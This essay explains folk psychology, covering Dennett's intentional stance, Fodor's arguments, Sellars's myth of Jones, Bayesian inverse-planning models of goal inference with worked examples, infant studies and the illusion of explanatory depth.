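# Folk psychology and the concept of a person as shortcuts for understanding other agents

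## What does it mean to understand someone without knowing how they work?

Folk psychology is the everyday practice of predicting and explaining what people do in terms of their beliefs, desires, feelings and character. Nearly everyone does this without knowing how a brain works. Since the middle of the twentieth century, philosophers and psychologists have argued over what the practice involves, how well it works, and why it works at all when people know so little about the brain.

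Suppose a neighbour says she will mow her lawn on Saturday. A listener who knows no neuroscience can predict a good deal from this remark and a general familiarity with people. The neighbour will probably be out mowing on Saturday. Heavy rain would change her mind, and so would news that her sister was in hospital, but a rise in the price of copper would not. If someone asks her why she is mowing, she will mention the length of the grass or the guests coming on Sunday. Although the mower is far simpler than she is, the listener can't tell from her remark whether it will start, because that depends on the fuel, the spark plug and the carburettor.

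People can also predict what a mower will do without knowing how it works. An owner whose mower has started every week since April will expect it to start again. (The philosopher Daniel Dennett uses the term "design stance" for predicting a thing from what its makers designed it to do.) But the owner can't tell from the mower's record what would stop the engine, whereas someone who hears the neighbour's remark has some idea of what would stop her, including events that have never happened to her before.

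The philosopher Jerry Fodor drew much the same contrast in *The Persistence of the Attitudes*, the opening chapter of his 1987 book *Psychosemantics*, using the example of a telephone call. A stranger in Arizona calls Fodor in New York and asks him to lecture there next Tuesday. Fodor says he will be at the airport on the 3 p.m. flight. Days later and thousands of miles away, he gets off the plane and the stranger is there to meet him. If he doesn't appear, the more likely explanation is a problem with the airline. Fodor says that mechanics is no use for predicting where his body will be next Thursday, and that by far the best way to find out is "ask me!" His impression is that people cope with one another "often rather better than we cope with less complex machines", though he says nobody can quantify this.

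Diane Gall (2014), in *Commonsense Psychology*, a dissertation largely about Fodor, doubts that the airport story contains anything to explain. When a customer asks for a coffee and a server brings one, she finds it odd to suggest that a theory had to connect the request to the result. She may be right that no theory is involved, but the customer correctly expected the coffee without knowing anything about the server's nervous system, and that still needs explaining.

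### The basic terms

Believing something means taking it to be true, and desiring something means wanting it to be true. Philosophers call both *propositional attitudes* because each is an attitude towards a proposition, something that could be true or false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* gives an example. You know that Jay wants to avoid Sally and that he has just heard she will be at tonight's party. You conclude that he now believes she will be there and that he will act on that belief to avoid her.

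A *causal model* represents a thing's parts and how a change in one produces a change in another. A mechanic has a causal model of a mower, but someone listening to a neighbour over the fence has no comparable model of the neighbour. An *agent* pursues goals based on how it takes the world to be. A *person* is an agent whom others also treat as answerable, someone who can give reasons, make promises and take the blame for breaking them.

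"Folk psychology" has a less settled meaning. Gall compares a dozen definitions from the literature and finds two ideas in them. Some writers mean a body of knowledge that people consult, and others mean a skill that they exercise. A person can have either without the other, since someone can know the facts about changing a car's oil and be unable to do it, and a pitcher can throw a curveball without being able to explain how. Here the term means the practice, whatever turns out to underlie it.

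### Three uses of "person"

The word "person" does at least three jobs, and arguments about persons often slide from one to another.

"Person" can mean a being that thinks, wants and feels, or one whom others can hold to account. *Conditions of Personhood* (Dennett, 1976) calls these the metaphysical and the moral notion, and traces the moral one to John Locke, who called "person" "a forensic term", one that assigns actions and their merit to whoever performed them. To show that the notions differ, Dennett gives the example of a man whom a court or doctor declares insane. Other people stop holding him accountable and withdraw most of his rights, but unless his insanity is severe, they talk to him and deal with him much as they did before. Dennett does think that the moral notion depends on the metaphysical one, because only a being with a mental life could be accountable.

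In the remaining use, a person is a being with moral or legal status, one that has rights. Arto Laitinen (2007) reports that philosophers standardly base this status on certain capacities. Tom Beauchamp (1999) disagrees in *The Failure of Theories of Personhood*. He argues that no set of cognitive properties confers moral standing, and that if accountability were the only basis for rights, human beings who cannot be accountable would have none. The three uses do not always apply to the same being. An infant's parents can predict her behavior from her desire for milk, and she has rights, but nobody blames her for screaming at night.

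P. F. Strawson defined a person as an entity that has both states of consciousness and bodily characteristics. Harry Frankfurt objected, as McDonald recounts in the journal *Existenz*, that this definition includes animals. Frankfurt has a point if the aim is to say what is special about human beings, but the breadth of the mental-state use does no harm for prediction, since people do predict what dogs will do from what they want. A dog cannot, however, announce what it will do or apologise later for not having done it. The neighbour can do both, and the listener's confidence may draw on both the mental-state use and the accountability use, because her remark shows what she intends and also gives her a commitment to keep. Mental states and accountability are therefore the main subject here, and moral and legal status is discussed only where it bears on them.

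### Two things a shortcut can save

A cognitive shortcut reaches a usable answer with less than a full causal account would need. It might require less information about the mechanism, or less computation to get from that information to an answer.

Dennett gives a good example of how folk psychology reduces the information a person needs. Loggers he met in the Maine woods said that a young spruce "wants" to spread its limbs, and that pines, unlike cedars, don't like wet feet. One can "trick" an apple tree into "thinking" it is spring by lighting a small fire under its branches in late autumn, and it will blossom. He writes that this way of talking "nicely circumvents one's ignorance of the controlling mechanisms", so the loggers can get by without knowing plant physiology.

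Attributing beliefs and desires to an agent can save computation even for someone who knows exactly how the agent works. A chess player who had a computer opponent's complete program could work through it by hand, but this would take far longer than the game allows. The player does better to assume that the machine wants to win and will pick a sensible move. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997, revised 2021) describes a similar general view of Dennett's, that an ideal physics could in principle predict everything perfectly and that attributing beliefs and desires is a "quick and dirty" substitute. On that view, the substitute would still be useful to someone who had all the physical facts but could not do the calculations in time.

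A method can save a great deal of one and little of the other. Fodor's other example is Hermia in *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, who wakes in a wood to find her lover Lysander gone and accuses Demetrius of murdering him. Fodor spells out how she must have got there. Lysander has said that he loves her, and what people say they feel is usually a fair guide to what they do feel. A man who loves her wishes her well, and would not willingly leave her alone in a dark wood. So he left unwillingly, and has probably come to harm. Demetrius is his rival, and must think that a living Lysander stands in his way. People try to bring about what they want, and by and large they succeed. Hence the murder. Hermia has used no information at all about anyone's insides, but the reasoning is long, and Fodor says he has left steps out. (She is also wrong. A fairy did it.)

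We need different experiments to test whether folk psychology saves information and whether it saves computation. If people predict a stranger well from two or three facts, that suggests they need little information, but it doesn't show how hard they had to think. If they answer quickly, or while busy with something else, that suggests the prediction takes little computation, but they may still have drawn on a lifetime of knowledge about people.

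Predictions that leave out the mechanism hold only "all else being equal". People who say they will mow do mow, all else being equal. Some philosophers object that a rule hedged in this way is either false or empty, since it amounts to "she will mow unless she doesn't". Fodor answers that geologists hedge too. A meandering river erodes its outside bank unless it freezes, dries up, or is dammed, and a geologist cannot list all the exceptions in the vocabulary of geology, but the rule is still informative. This answer seems right as far as it goes, but it also shows a weakness, which is that the exceptions may have to be explained by the mechanism that was left out. When brain damage leaves a man unable to recognise familiar objects, the explanation comes from neurology, and no one could have predicted the change from his beliefs and desires.

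### The idea under examination

The idea that the neighbour and her mower illustrate breaks into three claims.

1. Treating someone as a person takes little causal information about them.
2. People understand machines in a different way.
3. The method works well enough to rely on.

Folk psychology lets us understand people without knowing how they work, but it still includes some causes of their behaviour. Fodor holds that beliefs and desires cause behaviour, and someone who expects rain to keep a neighbour indoors is surely expecting the rain to make a difference to what she does. What they don't know is the mechanism, meaning which parts of her head do the deciding and how.

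The division between how we understand persons and how we understand machines is less secure than it looks. Dennett thinks the only good strategy against a good chess computer is to treat it as a rational opponent, but nobody who puts a dime in a candy machine needs to suppose that the machine now believes they want candy. The choice of method may therefore depend on the kind of behaviour we are trying to understand, which usually, but not always, differs between persons and machines.

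There is more agreement on the third claim than the disputes in this literature suggest. Fodor thinks the predictive success of commonsense psychology is "beyond rational dispute". Paul Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, wants neuroscience to replace it eventually, but even he grants that the average person explains and predicts others with "remarkable" facility and success. Neither philosopher measured this success, because both assume that every reader has noticed it.

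### Where the idea came from

In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), Wilfrid Sellars tells a story to explain how people could come to have a concept of thoughts without knowing about brains. He imagines ancestors whose language covers only public objects and events, including what people openly do and say. He calls this language "Rylean", after Gilbert Ryle, who had analysed talk of the mind as talk of dispositions to behave. The ancestors can say that an utterance means something or is true, and they have learned to explain what they see by supposing there are things they cannot see. But they have no notion of a thought going on inside someone.

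Then a genius called Jones notices that his fellows act intelligently even when they aren't reasoning aloud. To explain this, he proposes that spoken words are the last stage of a process that begins with "inner speech". A hungry man may say that something is edible and then eat it, but on Jones's theory the inner utterance, given his hunger, causes him to eat, and it would have occurred even if he had kept quiet. Because Jones models these inner episodes on speech, they share its main feature, which is being about things. He adds that they involve no hidden tongue and make no sound.

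Jones teaches the theory to the others, who use it on one another. Tom watches Dick and concludes from his behaviour that Dick is thinking it will rain. Dick can draw the same conclusion about himself from the same evidence. Jones then applauds when Dick says "I am thinking that..." and the evidence supports him, and frowns when it does not. Eventually Dick can use the terms of a theory for explaining other people to report his own thoughts, fairly reliably and without watching his own behaviour.

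Jones never needs physiology. Sellars says thoughts are "in" people as the collisions of molecules are "in" a gas. They may later turn out to be events in the brain, but Jones has no such idea and his theory does not depend on it. Chemists could likewise have built a good theory of chemical reactions before anyone had noticed electricity. Dick's training also helps explain why Fodor's advice to "ask me!" in the opening comparison works on a person but not on a lawnmower. The advice works only on a creature that can report its own intentions, and a lawnmower can't be trained to do that.

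Sellars presents the story as fiction. Paolo Tripodi restates it as a conditional in *Revisiting the Myth of Jones*: if a community with certain resources learned this theory and went through this training, its members would acquire the concept of a thought. This shows that people could acquire the concept this way, but it isn't evidence that anyone did. Fodor, for one, expects that humans are born with it.

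Sellars thought it incorrect to call our concepts of inner episodes theoretical without qualification, but later philosophers took the word "theory" more literally. David Lewis proposed in the early 1970s that "belief" and "desire" get their meaning from the platitudes everyone accepts about them, much as "electron" gets its meaning from physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists "the person theory of humans" as one name for the everyday practice of understanding people, and traces it to Churchland's 1979 book *Scientific Realism and the Plasticity of Mind*. The name treats the concept of a person as a theory that the rest of us apply to the organisms a physiologist might study. By 1981 Churchland was using "folk psychology" for a shared "body of lore" about how circumstances, inner states and behaviour are connected. He argued that a Martian with a quite different mind could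 learn this lore and apply it to us correctly.

In 1986, as Gall recounts, Robert Gordon and Jane Heal independently proposed that people predict one another by simulation rather than by applying a learned body of lore. They imagine themselves in the other person's position, decide what to do, and expect the other person to do the same. Churchland's Martian would have trouble with this method because its own decisions would be a poor guide to ours.

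## How do beliefs and desires yield a prediction?

An observer can't predict what someone will do from her beliefs and desires alone. The neighbour may want short grass and believe that the mower is in the shed, but the observer still needs a reason to expect her at the shed and not at the cinema. According to Dennett, the observer assumes she is rational, meaning roughly that she will do what makes sense given what she believes and wants. Psychologists have since turned this assumption into equations and compared the results with people's judgements.

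### Three ways to predict an alarm clock

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes three strategies, which he calls stances, for predicting what a thing will do. The *physical stance* is to find out what the thing is made of and what is acting on it, and then apply the laws of physics. A chemist does this, and so does a cook who knows what happens to a pot on a hot burner.

People almost always predict when an alarm clock will ring from its dial rather than its physics. If the alarm hand points to seven, they expect it to ring at seven, and they neither know nor care whether it runs on a spring, a battery or sunlight. They are using the *design stance* again, since they assume that the clock's makers meant it to ring at the time on the dial and that it works. Someone who wants a more exact prediction can study the gears, still without asking what metal they are made of. But the design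 stance covers only what the makers planned for, so predicting what the clock will do when full of liquid helium requires going back to physics.

The *intentional stance* means treating something as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett introduced all three stances in *Intentional Systems* (1971), using the example of a chess computer. A player who expects the computer to make a sensible move assumes both that its program is good and that it runs correctly. This makes the intentional stance riskier than the design stance, because its predictions can fail if the machine breaks down and also if it works perfectly but plays badly.

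A person can take any of the stances toward the same computer, depending on their purpose. A programmer who wants to improve it needs the design stance, and a repairman needs the physical stance. Either of them may later play against it, and would then use the intentional stance.

### The intentional stance, step by step

The observer first decides to treat the thing as rational. An ideally rational agent would believe everything that follows from its beliefs and would never believe two contradictory things. Nobody is this rational, and Dennett says that observers begin with the ideal and lower their estimate of the agent's rationality when they have to. They need to work out only those consequences of a person's beliefs that bear on her present situation, since working out all of them would take forever.

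Beliefs and desires yield a prediction only if we assume that the agent will act sensibly on them, even though everyone knows that agents don't always do so. In the 1971 paper, Dennett illustrates why with a mouse that can see a cat waiting at one mousehole and cheese at another. Everyone expects the mouse to go for the cheese, given its beliefs about the cat and the cheese and its desires to eat and to stay alive. But if the mouse might just as well do something utterly stupid, it might run to the cat, and attributing beliefs to it would not help an observer predict what it will do.

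Next the observer works out what the agent ought to believe. Dennett's main rule is that people come to know the truths that their experience makes available to them, provided those truths matter to them. A woman who has been standing in her garden for ten minutes knows whether it is raining. Observers hold to this rule quite firmly, and few will believe a man who watched someone load a gun but says he didn't know it was loaded. The rule is limited to truths that matter because someone can spend an hour in a room without learning the ratio of people in spectacles to people in trousers. Even so, it somewhat overestimates what people know, since they forget even important things.

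The rule about exposure also attributes only truths, so false beliefs need separate treatment. Dennett says that an observer who attributes a false belief must have a story about how the mistake arose, and that the story will consist mostly of true beliefs. A man who believes something false because Jones told him so is right that Jones told him, that Jones is clever and that Jones meant no deceit. A man who wrongly thinks there is a snake on the barstool is right that he is in a bar, that the stool is a yard away and that he seems to see a snake. Without such a story, observers resist attributing the error. A biologist Dennett knew once took a call from a man in a bar who wanted to settle a bet and asked whether rabbits were birds. When the biologist said they weren't, the man said "Damn!" and hung up. Dennett thinks it would take some explaining before anyone accepted that the caller had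 really believed rabbits were birds. He guesses that the rule about exposure covers more than nine-tenths of what a person believes, although he doubts that anyone could count beliefs.

The observer then works out what the agent ought to want. Dennett's basic list for human beings is survival, freedom from pain, food, comfort, procreation and entertainment. Mentioning one of these desires usually ends a series of "why?" questions, because they need no further explanation. Other desires come from beliefs about how to get something else the agent wants. The neighbour wants petrol because she wants to mow, and she wants to mow because her guests will sit on the lawn. A strange or self-destructive desire, like a false belief, needs a special explanation.

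Speech lets us attribute far more specific beliefs and desires to people. No one could guess from a diner's behaviour that he wanted a two-egg mushroom omelette with French bread and a half bottle of chilled white Burgundy, but he can say so. Dennett warns that words can also make a desire look more exact than it was. He jokes about a customer who asks for some baked beans and a waiter who replies, "How many?" Real customers often have to name something definite to get anything, and once they have named it they acquire an interest in getting exactly that.

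Finally, the observer works out what an agent with these beliefs and desires should do, and predicts that the agent will do it. Often several actions are sensible, so the method narrows the options without identifying a single one. A chess position usually allows many legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen are worth considering. Similarly, an observer can't predict a stock trader's exact purchases but may be confident that the trader won't buy shares in utilities today.

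An advantage of predictions this coarse is that an observer can chain them together. Dennett, writing during the Cold War, imagines the US secretary of state announcing at a news conference that he is a paid KGB agent. This would be unprecedented, yet anyone could predict what would follow. The president would consult the cabinet and suspend him, reporters would write about the news conference, editors would comment on the reports, and readers would write letters about the comments.

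When a prediction fails, according to Dennett, people first suppose that the other person didn't hear, doesn't know English, or cares about something more than they thought. They rarely conclude that the person is irrational. This habit is usually reasonable, but it makes the method look suspiciously hard to refute, because an observer with enough freedom to adjust beliefs and desires can make any action look sensible afterwards. The rule about exposure limits that freedom. The observer uses it to work out what the person should believe before the person acts, so the prediction can turn out wrong.

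The philosopher Stephen Stich had a different objection, that people often have irrational beliefs and a strategy that begins from ideal rationality is no help in understanding them. Dennett concedes part of this. When someone deceives himself or seems to believe contradictory things, the rules don't clearly determine what he believes. But ordinary observers cope with many such cases, so they must be using something besides the ideal of rationality.

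### Two telephone calls

Dennett compares the intentional stance with the physical stance in a story about a contest. The story grew out of an objection by Robert Nozick, who asked whether Martians clever enough to predict everything humans did from physics alone would still regard them as believers. (Whether beliefs are real is a separate question from how people use them to predict.) In the story, one of these Martians and an ordinary human, the Earthling, watch the same event and compete to predict what will happen next.

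The Earthling and the Martian hear Mrs Gardner answer the telephone in her kitchen. She greets the caller as "dear" and asks whether he is coming home early, within the hour, and bringing the boss to dinner. She tells him to pick up a bottle of wine on the way and to drive carefully. Both observers predict that within an hour a large metal vehicle with rubber tyres will stop in the drive and two human beings will get out, one holding a paper bag with a bottle of alcoholic fluid in it.

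The Earthling has used one side of a short conversation and his general knowledge of English and of people. He knows that a man who is coming home with his boss will probably travel by car, that shops sell wine in bottles, and that someone who stops to buy wine will get back into the car afterwards. He doesn't know which route the car will take, or anything about its engine or the driver's nervous system.

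The Martian has calculated the outcome moment by moment from the physical state of everything that could affect it. For example, the car slows down at an intersection five miles from the house. If it hadn't, it would have hit another vehicle, whose path the Martian has had to compute over several hundred metres. The Earthling has never heard of this intersection. He expects the driver to avoid collisions at any point on the route because the driver wants to get home alive. Dennett says the Earthling's success would look like magic to a Martian who had no notion of wanting.

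Dennett made the contest up, so it can't show that people are good at predicting one another, but it does illustrate how little the two predictors' evidence overlaps. Dennett himself points out a flaw in it. To compete with the Earthling, the Martian must already think of him as someone who believes his own prediction and wants to win.

Fodor's airport example has the same structure but involves less physics. Fodor accepts a stranger's telephone invitation to lecture and flies out days later. The stranger first infers an intention from the sounds he hears, because a man who utters the words "I'll be at your airport on the 3 p.m. flight" intends to be there. He then infers behaviour from the intention, because a man who intends to be there will do whatever it takes to arrive, barring mechanical failures and acts of God. All he knows about Fodor is what Fodor said on the telephone. Fodor knows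 as little about him, but expects someone to be waiting at the airport.

Each step can go wrong. The speaker might be lying, talking in his sleep, or quoting the sentence as an example of a falsehood, or he might speak only Urdu and have made the English sounds by accident. The stranger doesn't check any of this, and Fodor argues that he hardly ever needs to. Fodor finds it remarkable that the method works between strangers and outside the laboratory, where nobody controls what else is going on. He jokes that if people predicted the weather as well, no one would ever get wet feet. The contrast is fair, since the weather surely has simpler causes than a lecture tour does.

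Both examples depend on describing behaviour as action rather than movement. The burnt child avoids the fire, as Fodor says, but which movements count as avoiding it depends on where the child and the fire are. Dennett makes a similar point about a stockbroker who orders 500 shares of General Motors. His Martians could predict the exact motions of the broker's fingers on the telephone and still fail to notice that countless other motions, by other people, would have placed the same order and had much the same effect on the market. The Earthling needs to predict only that the broker will place the order, and can ignore the finger motions.

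Both examples are also easy because the people in them announce their plans. Often people don't, and an observer has to infer what they want from what they do. Gall illustrates this with a story about her fiftieth birthday. Her friends have avoided mentioning the day for two weeks, but they keep asking which books and films she likes. Her wife, Andi, has thrown surprise parties before and thinks a fiftieth birthday is important. Gall concludes that there will be a party at home, so she stays in her office until six to give the guests time to arrive. She has inferred an intention from past behaviour and used it to predict new behaviour.

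### Inverse planning

Fodor says that people who reason this way must be relying on "an implicit decision theory". An observer can't predict what a person will do from her preferences alone, because her actions always depend on her beliefs too. Fodor didn't write the decision theory down, but *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) does, at least for simple cases.

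A planner starts from a goal and works out which action would achieve it. An observer who has seen only the action can run the same reasoning in reverse, by asking which goals would have made that action a sensible choice. This is *inverse planning*, and its central formula is an application of Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

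P(goal) is how probable the observer thought each goal was before seeing the action. P(action | goal) is how probable the action would be if the person had that goal. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer multiplies the two numbers for each goal and then scales the results so that they add up to 1.

The assumption of rationality comes in through P(action | goal):

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × utility)

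Utility is a number for how well an action serves the goal, minus the action's drawbacks. The exponential function, exp, turns every utility into a positive number and gives the larger ones much more weight. The parameter β (beta) sets how reliably the person picks the best action. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and at a high β she nearly always chooses the best action. In between, she makes mistakes, but the lower an action's utility, the less often she chooses it.

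In an invented example, the neighbour is walking to her shed, where she keeps both her mower and her bicycle. She cycles more often than she mows, so an observer assigns a probability of 0.3 to her wanting to mow and 0.7 to her wanting to cycle. Then she picks up the fuel can. Taking the can has a utility of +2 if she wants to mow and −2 if she wants to cycle, since the can is heavy and she doesn't need fuel for the bicycle. Leaving the can has a utility of 0 either way, and β is 1.

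- If she wants to mow, the probability that she takes the can is exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(0)), or about 0.88.
- If she wants the bicycle, it is exp(−2) / (exp(−2) + exp(0)), or about 0.12.
- Multiplying by the starting probabilities gives 0.88 × 0.3 ≈ 0.264 for mowing and 0.12 × 0.7 ≈ 0.083 for cycling.
- Scaling these to add up to 1 gives 0.264 / (0.264 + 0.083), or about 0.76, for mowing.

So the probability that she wants to mow rises from 0.3 to about 0.76 after one glimpse of her with the fuel can. It would have fallen to about 0.05 if she had left the can where it was.

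The observer can now predict what she will do next by averaging over the goals she might have. If wheeling out the mower has the same utilities as taking the can, the probability that she will wheel it out is 0.76 × 0.88 + 0.24 × 0.12, or about 0.70, up from about 0.35 before she touched the can.

The result depends heavily on how rational the observer assumes she is. With β at 2, taking the can would raise the probability of mowing to about 0.96. With β at 0.5, it would raise it to only 0.54. With β at 0, the probability would stay at 0.3, because random actions carry no information about what she wants.

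None of these numbers describes the neighbour's brain, but they depend on a good deal of other knowledge, including what fuel is for, how heavy a full can is and how often she cycles. The formula doesn't explain where that knowledge comes from. The only irrationality it allows for is random error. If a forgetful neighbour always carried the fuel can out to her bicycle, an observer using the formula would become more and more confident that she wanted to mow. An observer who knew about her habit would have to add it to the formula separately.

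### Infants and efficient action

People seem to expect sensible action long before they can explain it. In *Taking the Intentional Stance at 12 Months of Age* (1995), György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and colleagues showed one-year-olds an animation in which a small circle jumped over a barrier to reach a larger circle. Once the infants were used to this, the experimenters removed the barrier and showed the small circle either making the same jump or taking a new, straight path to its goal. The infants looked longer at the jump, even though they had already seen it many times. Infants tend to look longer at events they don't expect, so these infants had apparently expected the circle to take the shortest path. Other infants, who had first seen the circle jump with nothing in its way, showed no such difference.

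Later experiments by the same group extended the result. Baker and colleagues summarise the work as showing that infants between six and twelve months old can infer any one of the surroundings, the action and the goal from the other two. For instance, an infant who sees a shape jump on its way to a goal will expect something to be in its path.

Beliefs play no part in this. Gergely and Csibra call it the *teleological stance*, and suggest that an understanding of beliefs later develops from it. It works as long as the agent can see everything that matters, because its beliefs then match the facts. We can't tell from looking times whether an infant thinks the circle wants anything, but they suggest that the expectation of efficient action appears early and applies even to a shape with no face or limbs.

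### Aliens in a maze

Baker and colleagues built their formal model on this belief-free version and tested it on adults. They begin with a woman who is walking down a street, stops, turns round and runs the other way. She may be erratic, she may have changed her mind, or she may have finished an errand, such as posting a letter, and be hurrying to the next. The researchers wrote a model for each explanation. In the first, the agent has a single fixed goal, so every detour counts as error. In the second, its goal can change along the way. In the third, it can have a subgoal, a place it means to visit first. They also tried a much simpler rule, which ignores the rest of the path and takes the goal to be whatever the agent has just moved towards.

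The participants, from a subject pool at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, watched a dot move around a grid with walls. The experimenters told them that each dot was an intelligent alien. In the first experiment, 16 people saw 99 short animations on a grid of 17 squares by 9, with three possible goals marked A, B and C. Each animation stopped before the alien reached its goal, and the participants rated how likely each goal was.

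People's ratings depended on what the alien could have done as well as on what it did. In some mazes, a wall stood between the alien and goal B, and the alien went around the end of it. If the wall was solid, people thought at that stage that A and B were about equally likely. If the wall had a gap, they thought B was much less likely, presumably because an alien heading for B would have gone through the gap. The rule about the latest move can't explain this difference, because the latest move is the same in both cases.

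In the second experiment, another 16 people saw a whole path and judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw up to four paths by one alien and predicted which of two routes it would take from a new starting place. This tested whether they had noticed a subgoal. A person who detours to the same corner from several starting points probably wants something there, while one small detour may mean nothing. The table gives the correlation between each model's output and the participants' average judgements, where 1 would be a perfect match.

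| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | Future path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoal on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

These correlations are impressive, and in each experiment the best inverse planning model beat the simple rule by more than chance would explain. In the first experiment, though, the correlations were 0.97 for the inverse planning model and 0.96 for the simple rule. All the models' results were similar for most of the animations, and the difference came from a small set of paths that the researchers had designed to distinguish the models. The third experiment is better evidence that people do something like inverse planning, because the simple rule did badly there even after the researchers had adapted it to predict future paths.

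The changing-goal model did best in the first two experiments and the subgoal model did best in the third, so people seem to have several ideas of what a goal can be. The research doesn't fully explain how they choose between them. The researchers also fitted β separately for each experiment, and the best values were 2, 0.5 and 5, respectively. The value may have been low in the second experiment partly because the instructions said scientists weren't sure how the aliens decided where to go.

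The participants had a lot of help, because they knew that the dots were agents and, in the first two experiments, had a list of possible goals. The correlations also measure how well people agreed with a model, not whether they were right, since the aliens had no real goals.

### A student looking for lunch

An alien that can see the whole maze has no chance to be mistaken. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, added false beliefs. (*Mentalizing* is working out what another individual believes, wants or feels.)

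In the main example, a hungry student leaves his office to find lunch. Three food trucks, one Korean, one Lebanese and one Mexican, sometimes come to campus, but there are only two parking spots, and a spot may be empty. The student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck there, turns back and goes to the Korean truck.

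Sixteen people rated what the student wanted and what he had believed at the start. They judged that he liked Mexican food best, then Korean, then Lebanese, and that he had probably expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building. The Mexican truck doesn't appear anywhere in the scene, so no rule based on finding the object an agent is moving towards could have produced this answer.

The researchers' model reaches this inference by adding two stages to inverse planning. The student sees whatever is in his line of sight, combines it with what he already believed, and then acts to get what he wants with little effort. For each of many combinations of starting beliefs and desires, the observer multiplies its initial plausibility by how well it explains each step the student took. A student who liked Korean food best would have stopped at the first truck, and one who liked Lebanese best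 would have stayed at the second, which leaves the possibility that he was hoping for Mexican.

This is close to Dennett's rule for false beliefs. The observer explains the student's mistake mostly with truths, namely that the Mexican truck sometimes comes, that there is a second parking spot, and that he couldn't see it from his office. The observer can also use the same reasoning to learn about the world. If the student goes round the building and doesn't come back, there is probably a truck behind it that he prefers to the Korean one, even if the observer can't see that side either.

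Baker and colleagues compared the full model with versions that lacked a part. In one, the student always knew where the trucks were, so he had no false beliefs. In another, walking took him no effort. A third alternative left out mental states and predicted people's ratings from the direction of movement, with 10 adjustable weights in the study's first experiment and 48 in the second. The full model closely matched people's judgements across many scenarios, and the comparisons showed that each of its parts contributed to the match.

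The part about walking applies more widely. Julian Jara-Ettinger and colleagues use the term *naive utility calculus* for the assumption that people choose whatever brings the greatest reward after they subtract the time, effort or money it takes. Under this assumption, an observer can learn more from some choices than from others. If the neighbour drives forty minutes to buy bread when the corner shop sells it, she must value that bread a good deal. If she buys it at the corner shop, she may love the bread there or may just not feel like driving. The student's walk was informative in the same way, because he had a good lunch in front of him and still walked further to look for something else.

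### The computation can be very hard

Inverse planning needs very little information about mechanisms, but it may need a lot of computation. Any behaviour fits an unlimited number of goals, and Baker and colleagues note that working backwards from behaviour is considerably harder than planning forwards, since the observer may have to search a very large set of possibilities. That set can grow quickly even in their maze, which has 153 squares and three final goals. Ignoring the walls, there are about 460 possible plans if the alien may visit one square on the way and more than ten million if it may visit three in order, and a real setting such as a kitchen is far more complex.

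Mark Blokpoel, Iris van Rooij and colleagues raised this problem in *A computational-level explanation of the speed of goal inference* (2013). Bayesian inference in general is NP-hard, which means in practice that no known method solves every case quickly, and that the time needed can grow explosively with the size of the problem. A model could therefore match people's judgements about a dot in a maze but be too slow to explain how they follow a conversation at a party. If people infer goals in a second or two, they can't be solving the general problem exactly.

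People probably infer each other's goals partly by approximation. They might consider a few likely goals and ignore the rest. But approximation isn't enough by itself, because approximate Bayesian inference is also NP-hard in general. Considering a few goals helps only if the right one is likely to be among them.

Another reply is that the equations describe which answer people reach, not the steps they take to reach it. Many psychologists understand such models this way. Van Rooij has argued that this reply doesn't remove the difficulty, because if no method could find the answer in the time available, people aren't finding it.

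People might also rely on simple rules most of the time. The maze results give this some support, because a rule based only on the latest move did nearly as well as full inverse planning when people judged an alien's current goal. But it did much worse when they predicted a new path, so simple rules can't be the whole explanation.

Blokpoel and colleagues prefer to look for features of ordinary situations that make the problem easy. A woman walking towards a shed on a Saturday morning might have any of a thousand goals, but only two or three are worth considering. If an observer has to compare only a few goals, the computation may become manageable even though the general problem is not. This seems the most promising of the replies, although it leaves open how the observer knows which few goals to consider without first going through the thousand. It could also be tested by experiment. If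 people infer goals quickly only because they have so few to consider, they should become slower or less accurate as an experimenter adds more plausible ones.

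## How do people understand machines?

Many people have only a limited causal model of a lawnmower, so their understanding of it may differ less than it seems from their understanding of the neighbour who pushes it. A mower is simple enough for one person to understand completely, and most owners could say that an engine turns a blade, which cuts the grass. Many couldn't add much more, and they don't notice how little they know until someone asks them to explain further.

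### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published twelve studies of how well people think they understand the way things work. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the basic procedure. Participants learned to use a 7-point scale by studying examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood 48 items, including a can opener and a zipper. For four of the items, they wrote a step-by-step explanation of how the item worked, in which each step had to cause the next. They were then asked a question that only someone who understood the mechanism could answer. In a similar later study, for example, they had to say how pulling the handle of a hand pump makes air enter the chamber. Finally, they read an expert's explanation.

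The participants' ratings of their own understanding fell after they tried to explain the devices. Later researchers calculated an effect size of 0.49 from two of the 2002 studies, which means that the average rating fell by about half of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much ratings vary. The philosopher Petri Ylikoski (2009) says in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science* that the participants were often shocked by their own ignorance. Keil (2010) reports in *The Feasibility of Folk Science* that people who try to explain a cylinder lock, a flush toilet or a bicycle may come up with only one or two correct components, and may connect even those wrongly.

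Rozenblit and Keil called this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. Their first six studies established it, the next four compared different kinds of knowledge, and the last two examined the source of the confidence. To check whether people had rated themselves carelessly because they didn't expect a test, the researchers warned participants in one version that a test was coming. The ratings then fell by less, but Rozenblit and Keil say the drop was still significant, in a passage quoted by the blog Skeptophilia.

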